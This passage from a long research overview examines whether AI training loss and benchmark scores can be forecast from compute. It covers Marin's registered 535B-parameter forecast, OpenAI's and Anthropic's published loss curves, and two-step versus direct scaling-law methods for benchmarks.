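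Some of the changes were planned. From the start, Marin meant to spend about 80% of the tokens on ordinary pretraining and the other 20% on "mid-training", a later phase with a different selection of data. If the small models on the ladder went through the same phases, their losses already include the effect of the change. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* tries this approach on Delphi models, using small runs to predict the loss of larger ones, at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, after a change of data. The predictions get worse when the largest of the small runs are left out, and eventually the fit fails. A team can therefore forecast the effect of a planned change if it takes enough small models through the same change.

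Marin had to make an unplanned change while training an earlier model with 32 billion parameters. Its retrospective describes the approach as starting to train, measuring a great deal and making changes along the way. The loss became unstable after about 70,000 steps, and the team had to alter the architecture mid-run to rescue it. A forecast registered at launch would have applied to a different architecture from the one that finished training.

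A partial clean test is still possible for the 535B model. The ladder also predicts the loss at intermediate stages of training, as Huxiu explains, so anyone can compare the live curve with those predictions up to the first change that affects the loss. After that point, the comparison also reflects the effect of that change.

### What a "lower bound" can refute

Open Athena qualified its forecast by saying it would keep improving the model during the run, so the prediction would "serve as a lower bound on performance". The registered loss is therefore an upper bound. A final loss clearly above it would count against the forecast, while one far below it would be a miss only in a two-sided test.

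The forecast is useful because it sets an upper bound on the loss, which rules out the high loss that someone who thinks scaling is failing would expect. But improvements to the training recipe could lower the loss enough to hide a real slowdown.

Suppose the exponent in the scaling law halves as soon as compute goes beyond the small runs. A 300-fold increase in compute would then lower the reducible loss only as much as a 17-fold increase would under the original law, because 17 is about the square root of 300. To reach the forecast anyway, the team would need improvements worth another factor of 17 in compute. Hall credits the whole move from the Delphi recipe to the 129B model's recipe with a theoretical gain of 6.7 times. Adjustments in the middle of a run, which affect only the remaining tokens, are very unlikely to be worth 17 times the compute.

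Improvements could mask a mild slowdown much more easily. If the exponent fell by a tenth, improvements worth a factor of about 1.8 would be enough. So if the 535B model's loss is at or below the registered number, that will be good evidence against a sudden wall between about 10²² and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but weak evidence about milder slowdowns.

The number also may not be a bound, since it is one only if every change lowers the loss on Paloma, and Marin had other aims. Held (2026) explains in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* that the team trained just over 1,000 small models to learn how the data mixture affects benchmark scores, and used the results to choose the mixture for its latest large run. More code and more examples of AI agents at work could make the model more useful but slightly worse at predicting Paloma's texts. Marin and a critic could then reasonably disagree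 over whether Marin had traded some loss for ability or the forecast had failed.

### Scaling or engineering?

Dial's first goal was to produce the best possible model by December with the 768 chips available, and its second was to show that Marin could train large mixture-of-experts models stably and predictably. These goals conflict whenever somebody finds an improvement halfway through, because adopting it makes the model better but makes the run a less clean test of the formula.

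Even with a fixed recipe, a forecast's accuracy depends on the engineering as well as the scaling law. In the month before launch, Dial's team found that a faulty calculation made the size of the model's last layer collapse about once in 10,000 steps, in about one run out of ten. Raising one learning rate by 20% made the signal that adjusts the model spike to about 60 times its normal level; the largest earlier spikes had been about 6 times. A third problem made the loss blow up, but only in models trained on unusually large amounts of text. Any of these problems could have ruined the large run, and outsiders might have mistaken the result for a failure of scaling.

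A correct loss forecast is more informative than a missed one. The loss matches the forecast only if the scaling law holds and the engineering works, unless a fault and an improvement happen to cancel out. A loss above the forecast could result from a failure of the scaling law or an engineering fault, so one would have to rule out engineering faults before concluding that the law failed.

The team also chose its designs partly because they were predictable. According to Dial, any large departure from the earlier models had to offer a bigger advantage to be worth adopting, because the evidence that those models were stable would no longer apply. This is sensible when a run occupies hundreds of chips for eleven weeks, but it means Marin's record shows that some recipes scale predictably without establishing how many others would.

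Different training recipes can have very different scaling curves. *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, reports that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading openly released Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Both models could be exactly where their own scaling laws put them. A successful forecast shows that a recipe scaled as predicted, but a better recipe may still reach the same loss with far less compute.

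### A test in particle physics

*Predict before you train* describes a simpler task than Marin's, because the physicists weren't trying to improve a product while they tested it. Their models classify jets, which are sprays of particles from simulated or real collisions, into 210 classes instead of processing language. The loss measures classification error.

The team fitted the Chinchilla law to 136 results from small models that each used at most 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The five larger models used to test the forecast had 16 million to 397 million parameters. The average error was 0.26%, and the largest error was for the smallest of the five. The error did not grow with compute, as it should have if the law became less accurate the further it was extrapolated.

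As in the worked example, the percentages make the forecast look more accurate than it was, because the measured loss fell only from 0.7859 to 0.7583 over the five models, while compute rose about 24-fold.

The falls in loss are a stricter test than the levels. From the first of the five models to the last, the loss fell by 0.0276, against a predicted 0.0240, so scaling seems to have worked slightly better than expected. Without the first model, the measured fall is 0.0123 against a predicted 0.0165, about a quarter less than expected, so whether the trend looks faster or slower than the law depends on that one model. The study is good evidence against a dramatic change in the curve, but it isn't enough to tell whether the curve bent slightly.

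Two details weaken this evidence further. The small models were trained on each jet at most once, while the five large ones went through the data about 2.8 times, and this repetition may have lowered their training loss. The physicists also published their predictions in the same paper as the results. They released the code and all five models, so others can repeat the fit, but unlike Marin's readers, theirs have to trust that the predictions came first.

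Still, this case is useful because it is so far from language. Its data, task and measure of error all differ from Marin's, yet the same formula gave a usable forecast.

### The distance to the largest models

Marin's 535B run used 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about nine times the compute of GPT-3 and about a seventh of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Its compute is closer to that of the best open models. Magic's figures imply that DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-3, or roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than three times what Marin used.

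The largest commercial runs probably use far more compute than Marin's largest run, but their developers seldom publish the figures. If compute had grown fourfold a year for three and a half years after GPT-4, in line with Epoch AI's trend, the largest run of late 2026 would use about 130 times GPT-4's compute and nearly 1,000 times Marin's. This estimate may be too high, especially for OpenAI if gw is right that the company stopped scaling up its pretraining for two years. Even at a tenth of the estimate, the models that people argue about would use about 100 times as much compute as Marin's largest run.

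Larger runs may also face a shortage of text, which Marin's didn't. Marin had collected about 25 trillion tokens, before removing duplicates, for a run of 18 trillion. *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, on LessWrong, projects that the text available for a leading model will fall short of what its compute calls for by a factor of 4 in 2028 and 15 in 2031. Loss would then fall more slowly than predicted by a scaling law fitted to runs with plentiful fresh text, and none of Marin's four forecasts tests this.

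## Can the loss figures of the leading companies serve as a test?

Marin's runs are too small to show what happens to loss in the largest models. Only the companies that train those models can show that. OpenAI released the loss of 13 models on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic responded with its own curve on 4 December. Loss falls in both series, which counts against the claim that pretraining has stopped improving. But both companies plotted loss against time instead of compute, and neither published a forecast for any of these models before training it. The figures therefore can't show whether loss fell as much as a scaling law predicts.

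### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5, from 2022, has a log-perplexity of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) and GPT-4 has one of about 0.91 (2.5). Later models have gone below 0.8, and one at about 0.76 (2.1) started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Even that model was, on average, slightly more uncertain about the next token in this code than if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens.

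Raschka takes the chart as confirmation that pretraining is not plateauing, and he is right about 2026. But at the end of 2025, the same chart would have shown almost no net progress since GPT-4, and someone could have used it to argue that pretraining was plateauing.

Pachocki published the figures to support his proposal for common limits. He thought the need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to justify giving competitors a clearer picture. A limit of this kind applies to the loss a model reaches, regardless of how it got there, which may be why the chart's horizontal axis shows dates rather than compute.

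### A threshold without a date

In his post, Pachocki also predicts "further transformative capabilities" as loss enters the range of about 0.68 to 0.70. That range includes 0.693, where perplexity is 2.

This claim gives a number on a named dataset, as a registered prediction would, but it has no date, so it can't fail by being late. It doesn't define "transformative", and "further" implies that some existing capabilities already qualify, but the claim doesn't list them. Only OpenAI can measure when a model enters the window, and it may change the test text, which overfeed.news quotes the company as calling its "current main evaluation dataset". If a model at 0.69 did nothing remarkable, OpenAI could reasonably say that post-training had not yet brought out its abilities.

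Pachocki does give a year in a second statement in the post. Pachocki thinks we could conceivably see an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that Pachocki expects AI itself to contribute to those discoveries. But because Pachocki says only that this "could conceivably" happen, the statement would still hold if no such advances came in 2027.

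Pachocki could turn the first statement into a prediction by saying, for example, that OpenAI will have a model with a loss of 0.70 or lower on this dataset by the end of 2027, and that within six months the model will solve at least three problems from a list published today. But this prediction would mainly test whether low loss brings new abilities. The post makes no numerical forecast about the separate question of whether more compute brings low loss.

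### Why did loss fall so fast in 2026?

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight segments to OpenAI's data, with a break in February 2026, leaving out one unreleased internal model. The rate was 0.022 a year in the first segment and 0.156 in the second, which is 7.1 times as steep. METR puts the ratio at roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

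Progress within the slow segment was also uneven. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, roughly as much as a rate of 0.022 a year gives for the whole period up to the break. GPT-4.5 then reached about 0.876 in early 2025, but GPT-5.2 was back near GPT-4's level at the end of that year. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores about the same as GPT-4.5. So part of the improvement in early 2026 only brought OpenAI back to a loss it had reached a year earlier with a large, expensive model. A company's loss on a chart like this rises when it chooses to sell a smaller model, even if it could have trained a better one.

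The most concrete alternative explanation to a general acceleration is the backlog that gw describes, in which OpenAI fixed its stalled pretraining and then applied the delayed research together with unused computing power. The evidence is mostly about timing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and March is close to the break in METR's fit. GPT-6.2 Astra probably came five or six months after Spud. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one more scale-up.

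gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that it is the explanation others have to beat. That seems fair. It accounts for both the flat years and the steep fall without any change in how AI research works. Its weakness is that it rests on an executive's description and on what people in the industry commonly believe, since OpenAI has not published the compute behind each point.

The explanations predict different things from here on, because a company can use up a backlog only once. gw infers from the chart's labels that the mathematical results came from GPT-6.2 Astra or a model that shares its pretraining. If so, OpenAI reached a loss of 0.76 about four years after GPT-3.5, an average fall of nearly 0.06 a year.

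| Rate of fall from 0.76 | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 a year (since February 2026) | 5 months | 6 months |
| 0.058 a year (average since GPT-3.5) | 12 months | 17 months |
| 0.022 a year (before February 2026) | 33 months | 44 months |

If gw is right, the middle row is the natural guess, because progress was abnormally slow in the flat years and abnormally fast in 2026. A model with a loss of 0.70 by the middle of 2027 would be evidence for a lasting acceleration. The unreleased model makes that result harder to interpret, since it already has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra and may be part of the way to 0.70.

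### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The lowest point is for the most capable system the company uses internally, which it does not sell.

In an update to its November analysis, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. As Techkoll relays it, part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This fits gw's account quite well, since a company that never stopped improving its pretraining has a smaller backlog of improvements to release. But if both companies' losses really did start falling faster in the same year, a problem specific to OpenAI can't be the whole explanation.

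Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool", partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic presumably has such forecasts for many points on its curve, and publishing them would have made the curve far more useful as a test.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists three of Kaplan's objections to basing a limit on loss. First, loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. Second, a developer can change its loss figure by rearranging training or reformatting the evaluation. Third, a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability. The third objection matters only for pacing, but the first two also weaken loss as evidence in the dispute over whether AI has hit a wall. A flat loss curve doesn't prove that AI has stalled, and a developer that wants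 a lower figure may be able to get one without building a better model.

According to Faisal, Kaplan also repeated a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is less than five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, whereas Epoch AI's growth trend implies about 130 times that estimate for the largest run of late 2026. 10²⁶ FLOP is also only about 37 times what Marin used for its 535B model. For Anthropic at least, the gap in compute between public tests and commercial models may be much smaller than the trend implies.

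The same disclosure makes Anthropic's curve harder to use as evidence for scaling. With the exponent of 0.15 from the worked example, using five times the compute removes about a fifth of the reducible loss. If Anthropic's loss has fallen by more than that since its models were at GPT-4's scale, better data and methods account for the rest. Critics who say that the gains from scale alone are running out could therefore accept the whole curve as accurate.

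### Loss and capability moved at different times

Kaplan's best evidence that loss misses a great deal comes from comparing the published losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

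Between GPT-4o and o3 the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 shows the reverse, with the lowest loss in the table but only the third-best score. However, it was not a reasoning model, so GPT-4o is a better comparison than o3, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. In Kaplan's summary, a low loss guarantees a minimum level of capability but does not set a maximum.

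The timing is also odd, because OpenAI's ECI scores sped up more than a year before the loss did. nostalgebraist separates the ECI trend by company and finds that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's scores sped up only in late 2025. When the loss sped up in 2026, neither ECI nor METR's capability index showed a matching break.

On 5 December three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation in a short note, which METR labels as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many output tokens to work on a problem. Pretraining loss measures only the first ability. ECI and METR's index let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores reflect both abilities, and the balance between the two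 has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

An earlier result from Epoch AI fits this. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability around the arrival of reasoning models and found it in all except an index built from WeirdML V2. A possible reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that this benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so the model has less room to benefit from long work.

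METR's explanation fits 2024 and 2025, when models learned to reason at length and loss barely moved. It fits 2026 less well. If pretraining suddenly improved seven times as fast and the use of output tokens kept improving as before, the indices should have bent upwards. For them to stay straight, gains from output tokens must have slowed at about the time gains from pretraining sped up. That could have happened if OpenAI moved its effort from one to the other, but the explanation would then depend on convenient timing. A more mundane possibility is that a point on ECI doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability, in which case a bend in loss need not produce a bend of the same shape in the index. Scoring the same OpenAI models with a strict limit on output would be one way to test METR's idea. If the idea is right, those scores should show a break in early 2026.

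### How much capability grows when loss stands still

Ivanov tried to measure the separation between loss and capability across many models instead of a few chosen pairs. This requires open-weight models, since outsiders can download them and compute their loss. The sample has 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the log-perplexity of its base model. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

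Between two models with equal loss, the one released a year later scores 6.9 ECI points higher on average (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, and the first figure is 52% of the second (interval 35% to 75%). If pretraining had stopped lowering loss and everything else had continued, these models' ECI scores would still have risen at about half the usual speed, and someone watching only the benchmarks could easily have missed the change.

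The figure is less general than it looks. Release date captures everything other than loss that changed over those 18 months, including better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and perhaps training aimed at the benchmarks themselves. The sample also begins after the switch to reasoning models, so it excludes jumps like the one from GPT-4o to o3, which added 22 points at constant loss in about a year. That is roughly three times Ivanov's rate, although AECI and ECI are different scales. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if companies could no longer lower loss and had to improve their models in other ways.

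### Different tokens and different text

OpenAI's loss of 0.76 can't be compared with a figure from Anthropic, because each company measures loss on its own code and in its own units. Kaplan says that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Even comparing slopes requires care, since texts differ in how much of their loss is reducible. It is safer to compare how much each company sped up relative to its own past, as METR did.

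OpenAI's models may not even be fully comparable with one another. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use a different tokenizer from GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the chart may not correct for this. The effect can be large because loss is an average per token. Suppose a passage of code is 300 tokens long under the old tokenizer and 270 under the new one. A model with an average loss of 0.91 under the old tokenizer has a total error of 273 on the passage. If the total stays the same under the new tokenizer, the average rises to 1.01, and the model seems worse by more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

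The real difference on code may be much smaller than 10%. But an uncorrected change in this direction would make GPT-4o and its successors look worse relative to GPT-4 than they are, and would account for some of the flat stretch after 2023. The steep fall in 2026 would remain, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Dividing the total error by the number of characters or bytes, which don't depend on the tokenizer, would correct for this. Ivanov normalised the open-weight losses to be independent of the tokenizer.

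Differences in training data are harder to correct. Patel and Han ruled out loss on a fixed text as the measure when they compared training datasets from different years, because it favors models trained on similar text. OpenAI's chart has the same problem. Its test text is code, so if newer models trained on a larger share of code, their loss would fall even if they were no better at predicting anything else. Toby Ord raised this objection soon after the chart appeared.

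Ivanov measured loss on three mixtures of text, consisting of web pages, code and miscellaneous material, all newer than any of the models' training data. Losses on the three mixtures rose and fell together, and the main result was the same with each. This makes it less likely that the choice of code alone produced OpenAI's curve, but doesn't rule it out. Ivanov's sample runs from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, so it contains very large differences in overall strength, which will show up on any kind of text. OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2025 differ in loss by a few hundredths, and a modest shift in the training mixture could matter. OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small.

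A company could manipulate its measured loss in many ways. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable. A developer facing a limit on how low its loss could go would have a reason to raise the measured figure in some subtler way. A developer that wanted to prove that scaling continues might instead lower it, most simply by training on more text like the test set.

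Smaller models already have a shared test. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) covers 546 domains of English text and code, and Marin uses this collection for its forecasts. *Paloma* also sorts submitted results by how comparable they are under published guidelines. But a public collection from 2023 is a poor choice for the leading companies, because copies of its texts may well be in their models' training data. Text written after a model's training data ends, like the text Ivanov used, avoids that problem as long as someone keeps collecting it.

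### What the companies would have to disclose

An obvious first step would be for OpenAI to publish the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, as Raschka requested. OpenAI could plot compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, as its GPT-4 report did, without revealing absolute figures. Readers could then compare all 13 models and check whether OpenAI did stop scaling up between 2023 and 2025.

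Outsiders still couldn't tell whether loss had fallen as much as it should, because they can't estimate the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code from this chart. With an assumed exponent of 0.15, the scaling law predicts that the drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 5 times the compute if the irreducible loss is 0.2, about 21 times if it is 0.5, and about 82 times if it is 0.6. If OpenAI disclosed that it had used 20 times the compute, the result would be disappointing in the first case, normal in the second and excellent in the third.

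A deeper problem is that OpenAI changed its data, architecture and methods many times between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A line through the points for all 13 models would therefore mix the effect of scale with the effect of several years of research, whatever the horizontal axis was.

The most helpful data would be two losses for each model: the one the company predicted from small runs with the same recipe, and the one the large model reached. If a model was forecast to reach 0.91 and did, that is no evidence of a wall, even if an older model had the same loss. A loss of 0.80 against a forecast of 0.76 might be evidence of one, although it would look like good progress on OpenAI's chart. Differences in text and tokenizer between companies would not affect this comparison, because each forecast and its result would use the same ones.

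If a company published its forecasts for past models, readers would have to trust that it had not picked the best ones. It could avoid this problem for future models by depositing the forecast with an outsider before the run starts. Kaplan has proposed placing third-party auditors inside AI companies to verify measurements on models that the public can't access. Those auditors could also hold the sealed forecast and measure the final loss on text of their own. The company could open the forecast when it releases the model, by which time competitors could study the model itself.

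## Can benchmark scores be predicted from training compute?

Most people who argue about whether AI scaling will continue care less about loss than about what AI systems can do, which they usually judge by benchmark scores. Researchers can predict some of these scores from training compute to within a few points. The successful forecasts are mostly for models straight out of pretraining, on benchmarks where smaller models already do better than guessing. Nearly all of these forecasts were made after the models had finished training. The main exception is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming ability.

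### Why scores can jump while loss falls smoothly

A model's loss can fall without its accuracy rising, because accuracy measures only how often the model's chosen answer is right. Suppose a model answers a four-choice question by picking the option it gives the highest probability. If the right answer's probability rises from 10% to 30% while one wrong answer stays at 40%, the loss on the right answer falls a great deal, but the model still gets the question wrong. Over many such questions, its accuracy can stay near the 25% expected from guessing.

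The effect is stronger when a task has many steps. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right and gets each one right with probability *p*, so it solves the task with probability *p*¹⁰. Suppose also that the loss per step, −ln *p*, halves whenever compute rises tenfold.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss per step | Steps right (*p*) | Tasks solved (*p*¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% |
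| 10²¹ | 0.40 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 10²² | 0.20 | 82% | 14% |
| 10²³ | 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.025 | 98% | 78% |

The loss follows the same rule in every row of the table. But on a test of 100 such tasks, the first model would almost certainly score zero and the second about two, so someone who saw only those scores might think that a tenfold increase in compute had barely helped. Someone who started with the scores at 10²² FLOP would see rapid progress. Real tasks are messier, because some steps are harder than others and a model may notice a mistake and fix it.

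A benchmark also mixes easy and hard questions. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that the overall curve therefore depends heavily on which questions the benchmark contains. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty separately from the test-taker's ability.

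### From compute to loss to accuracy

The two-step method first predicts a loss, then converts it into a score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to eight multiple-choice benchmarks in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*.

Their first step uses the Chinchilla law to predict "task loss", which is the model's loss on the text of the correct answer, given the question. They measure it per byte rather than per token, to reduce the influence of the tokenizer. The second step converts task loss *L* into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

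Accuracy = *a* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀))) + *b*

*L*₀ is the loss at the middle of the S, *k* sets the steepness, and *a* and *b* fix the bottom and the top. The flat ends of the curve represent models that are guessing and models that get nearly everything right.

To fit the first formula, the team trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. For the sigmoid, they also used partly trained versions of these models, which gave them about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy. They then predicted the scores of two much larger models from the OLMo 2 family. Training the ladder took about 1% as much compute as training the two targets together. The larger target, with 13 billion parameters, used about 200 times the compute of the largest ladder model.

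| Benchmark | Predicted score of the 13B model | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 77.2 | 87.2 |
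| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The MMLU forecast is remarkably good for a 200-fold extrapolation, but the same model scored 3.5 points below the forecast on CommonsenseQA and 11.1 points above it on ARC-Challenge. Someone who had registered a prediction for only one of these last two benchmarks might have announced a slowdown based on CommonsenseQA or an acceleration based on ARC-Challenge.

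On the two ARC benchmarks, errors in both steps lowered the predicted accuracy. The predicted task loss was too high, and the sigmoid gave too low an accuracy even for the true loss.

Bhagia and colleagues suggest identifying unpredictable benchmarks in advance by measuring how much the task loss fluctuates near the end of training in the largest ladder model. Across ten benchmarks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the sigmoid's error for the smaller target. The correlation falls to about 0.33 without Winogrande, which had by far the largest fluctuation and the largest error. The check may therefore catch a very noisy benchmark, but it can't reliably rank the others.

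Task loss also leaves out the wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice benchmark scores to this, because a model's choice depends on how much probability it gives to each wrong option. Bhagia's team tried including those options in the loss. The forecasts improved on some benchmarks, but the relative error on MMLU for the 13B model rose from 0.7% to 20.2%.

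Loss can be an even poorer guide to performance on hard reasoning problems. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for better signals in how a model processes an expert's written solution, such as how highly it ranks each token the expert used. According to Patel's summary, model rankings based on these signals had a correlation of 0.81 with the true order on unseen reasoning benchmarks, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on ordinary loss. Ranking existing models is easier than predicting a future model's score, but a better signal could replace task loss in the first step.

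### Delphi's score forecasts

Marin uses a version of the two-step method to forecast its Delphi models' scores on MMLU, HumanEval (164 short programming problems) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems). According to Marin Community, accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Delphi's small models can therefore provide data for the first step but little information about the upper part of the sigmoid.

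Marin fills the gap with models from other developers. It fits the scaling law to its own small models, using the probability of the right choice for multiple-choice questions and the loss per byte for written answers. It then fits the sigmoid to the other developers' models. This approach draws on *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), which used nearly 100 public models instead of training a new family. The paper assumes that a few underlying abilities explain most benchmark scores, and that each rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute within a model family.

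Using other people's models makes a forecast possible much earlier, but it assumes that a Delphi model and another company's model solve the same share of problems if they assign the same probability to correct solutions. This might not hold if, for example, one of them saw more exercises in the format of the test. Marin Community calls only Delphi's loss forecast, which was accurate to within 0.2%, "pre-registered", and the model's documentation gives no errors for the benchmark scores. The Paloma score that Open Athena announced for the 535B run is also a loss forecast.

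### From compute straight to accuracy

The direct method skips the loss. Krajewski's team at Apple fitted this law, in which *Q* is accuracy, *C* is training compute, and *A* and *α* are constants for each benchmark:

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^*α*

The invented ten-step task follows this law exactly, because −ln(*p*¹⁰) is ten times the loss per step, which falls as a power of compute. For multiple-choice benchmarks, the team first rescales accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1.

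Krajewski and colleagues at Apple ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the direct law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 points across twelve benchmarks and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison on the same models, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7. The two-step versions often fitted the small models better but predicted the large ones worse. The researchers attribute this to errors in the first step that grow in the second.

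Bhagia's team had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their one-step formula did worse than the two-step method on four of the eight benchmarks, and on CommonsenseQA the fit broke down. Differences in setup may explain the disagreement. Bhagia's team fitted seven constants to only 16 finished models, and their formula had to cover very different ratios of text to model size. Apple fitted two constants to far more runs, all with the same ratio. Apple also extrapolated by a factor of 6.7 rather than 200, so its results don't show which method is better for larger extrapolations.

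The direct law also depends on the training data. When the Apple team trained models on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, instead of a mixture with code and mathematics, the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics benchmarks, though their scores on general questions still rose predictably. A forecast of code or mathematics scores that gives compute but not the data mixture is therefore close to useless.

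### Formulas that rule a plateau in or out

Apple's main formula has no equivalent of irreducible loss, so it implies that accuracy would reach 100% with unlimited compute. The team also offers a version with a lower ceiling for benchmarks that contain mislabelled questions. A critic who expects accuracy to level off at 70% would reject the 100% ceiling, and a good fit to small models scoring far below 70% couldn't show who is right.

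Adding a constant creates the opposite risk, that a limit of one training recipe will be mistaken for a limit of scaling. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) includes such a constant in its fit to the Pythia models' GSM8K scores. The scores are measured by pass-at-*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. With few attempts, the fitted constant was about 2, which means that unlimited compute would raise the share of problems solved to only e^(−2), or about 14%. That ceiling is specific to Pythia's recipe. Apple's larger models, whose training data included a collection of mathematical reasoning, solved more than half of GSM8K with at most about twice the compute of the largest Pythia model, judging from the errors that the team reports.

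Schaeffer's team also tested how far ahead in compute such forecasts work. They hid the result of the most expensive Pythia model, trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and predicted it from cheaper models, gradually adding larger ones to the fit. For one attempt or 100 attempts per problem, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, it had to include models with at least about a thirtieth.

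Even then the error levelled off at about 10% for one or 100 attempts. This is 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate, so the range of pass rates it implies depends on the score. If the true pass rate is 50%, the forecast would be between about 47% and 54%. If it is 2%, the forecast would be between about 1.4% and 3%, a range that is narrow in percentage points but too wide to show whether the pass rate had risen by half.

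A third formula, based on the probability a model assigns to a reference solution, seemed more promising. Its constants were stable even when the team fitted it to models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target. However, its forecasts were no more accurate overall. It also requires the target's own probabilities, so a forecaster would have to predict those before the model exists.

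Some benchmarks don't follow any of these curves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that accuracy rises steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others, and falls on some. It replaces the formula with a neural network, trained on the records of many public models, that predicts a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a sigmoid law. Because it needs part of the accuracy record as input, it is better suited to forecasts made during a training run than to those made before one.

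*Universal scaling law* (2026) instead proposes a single mathematical framework for losses and evaluation metrics at any scale and any point in training. Tasks on which performance worsens with scale would be a good test of it.

### GPT-4 and the problems it left out

The best-known score prediction is in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, alongside the loss prediction. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's HumanEval results from models trained with at most about a thousandth of the compute. It says it registered the forecast before training ended, using only information available before training began.

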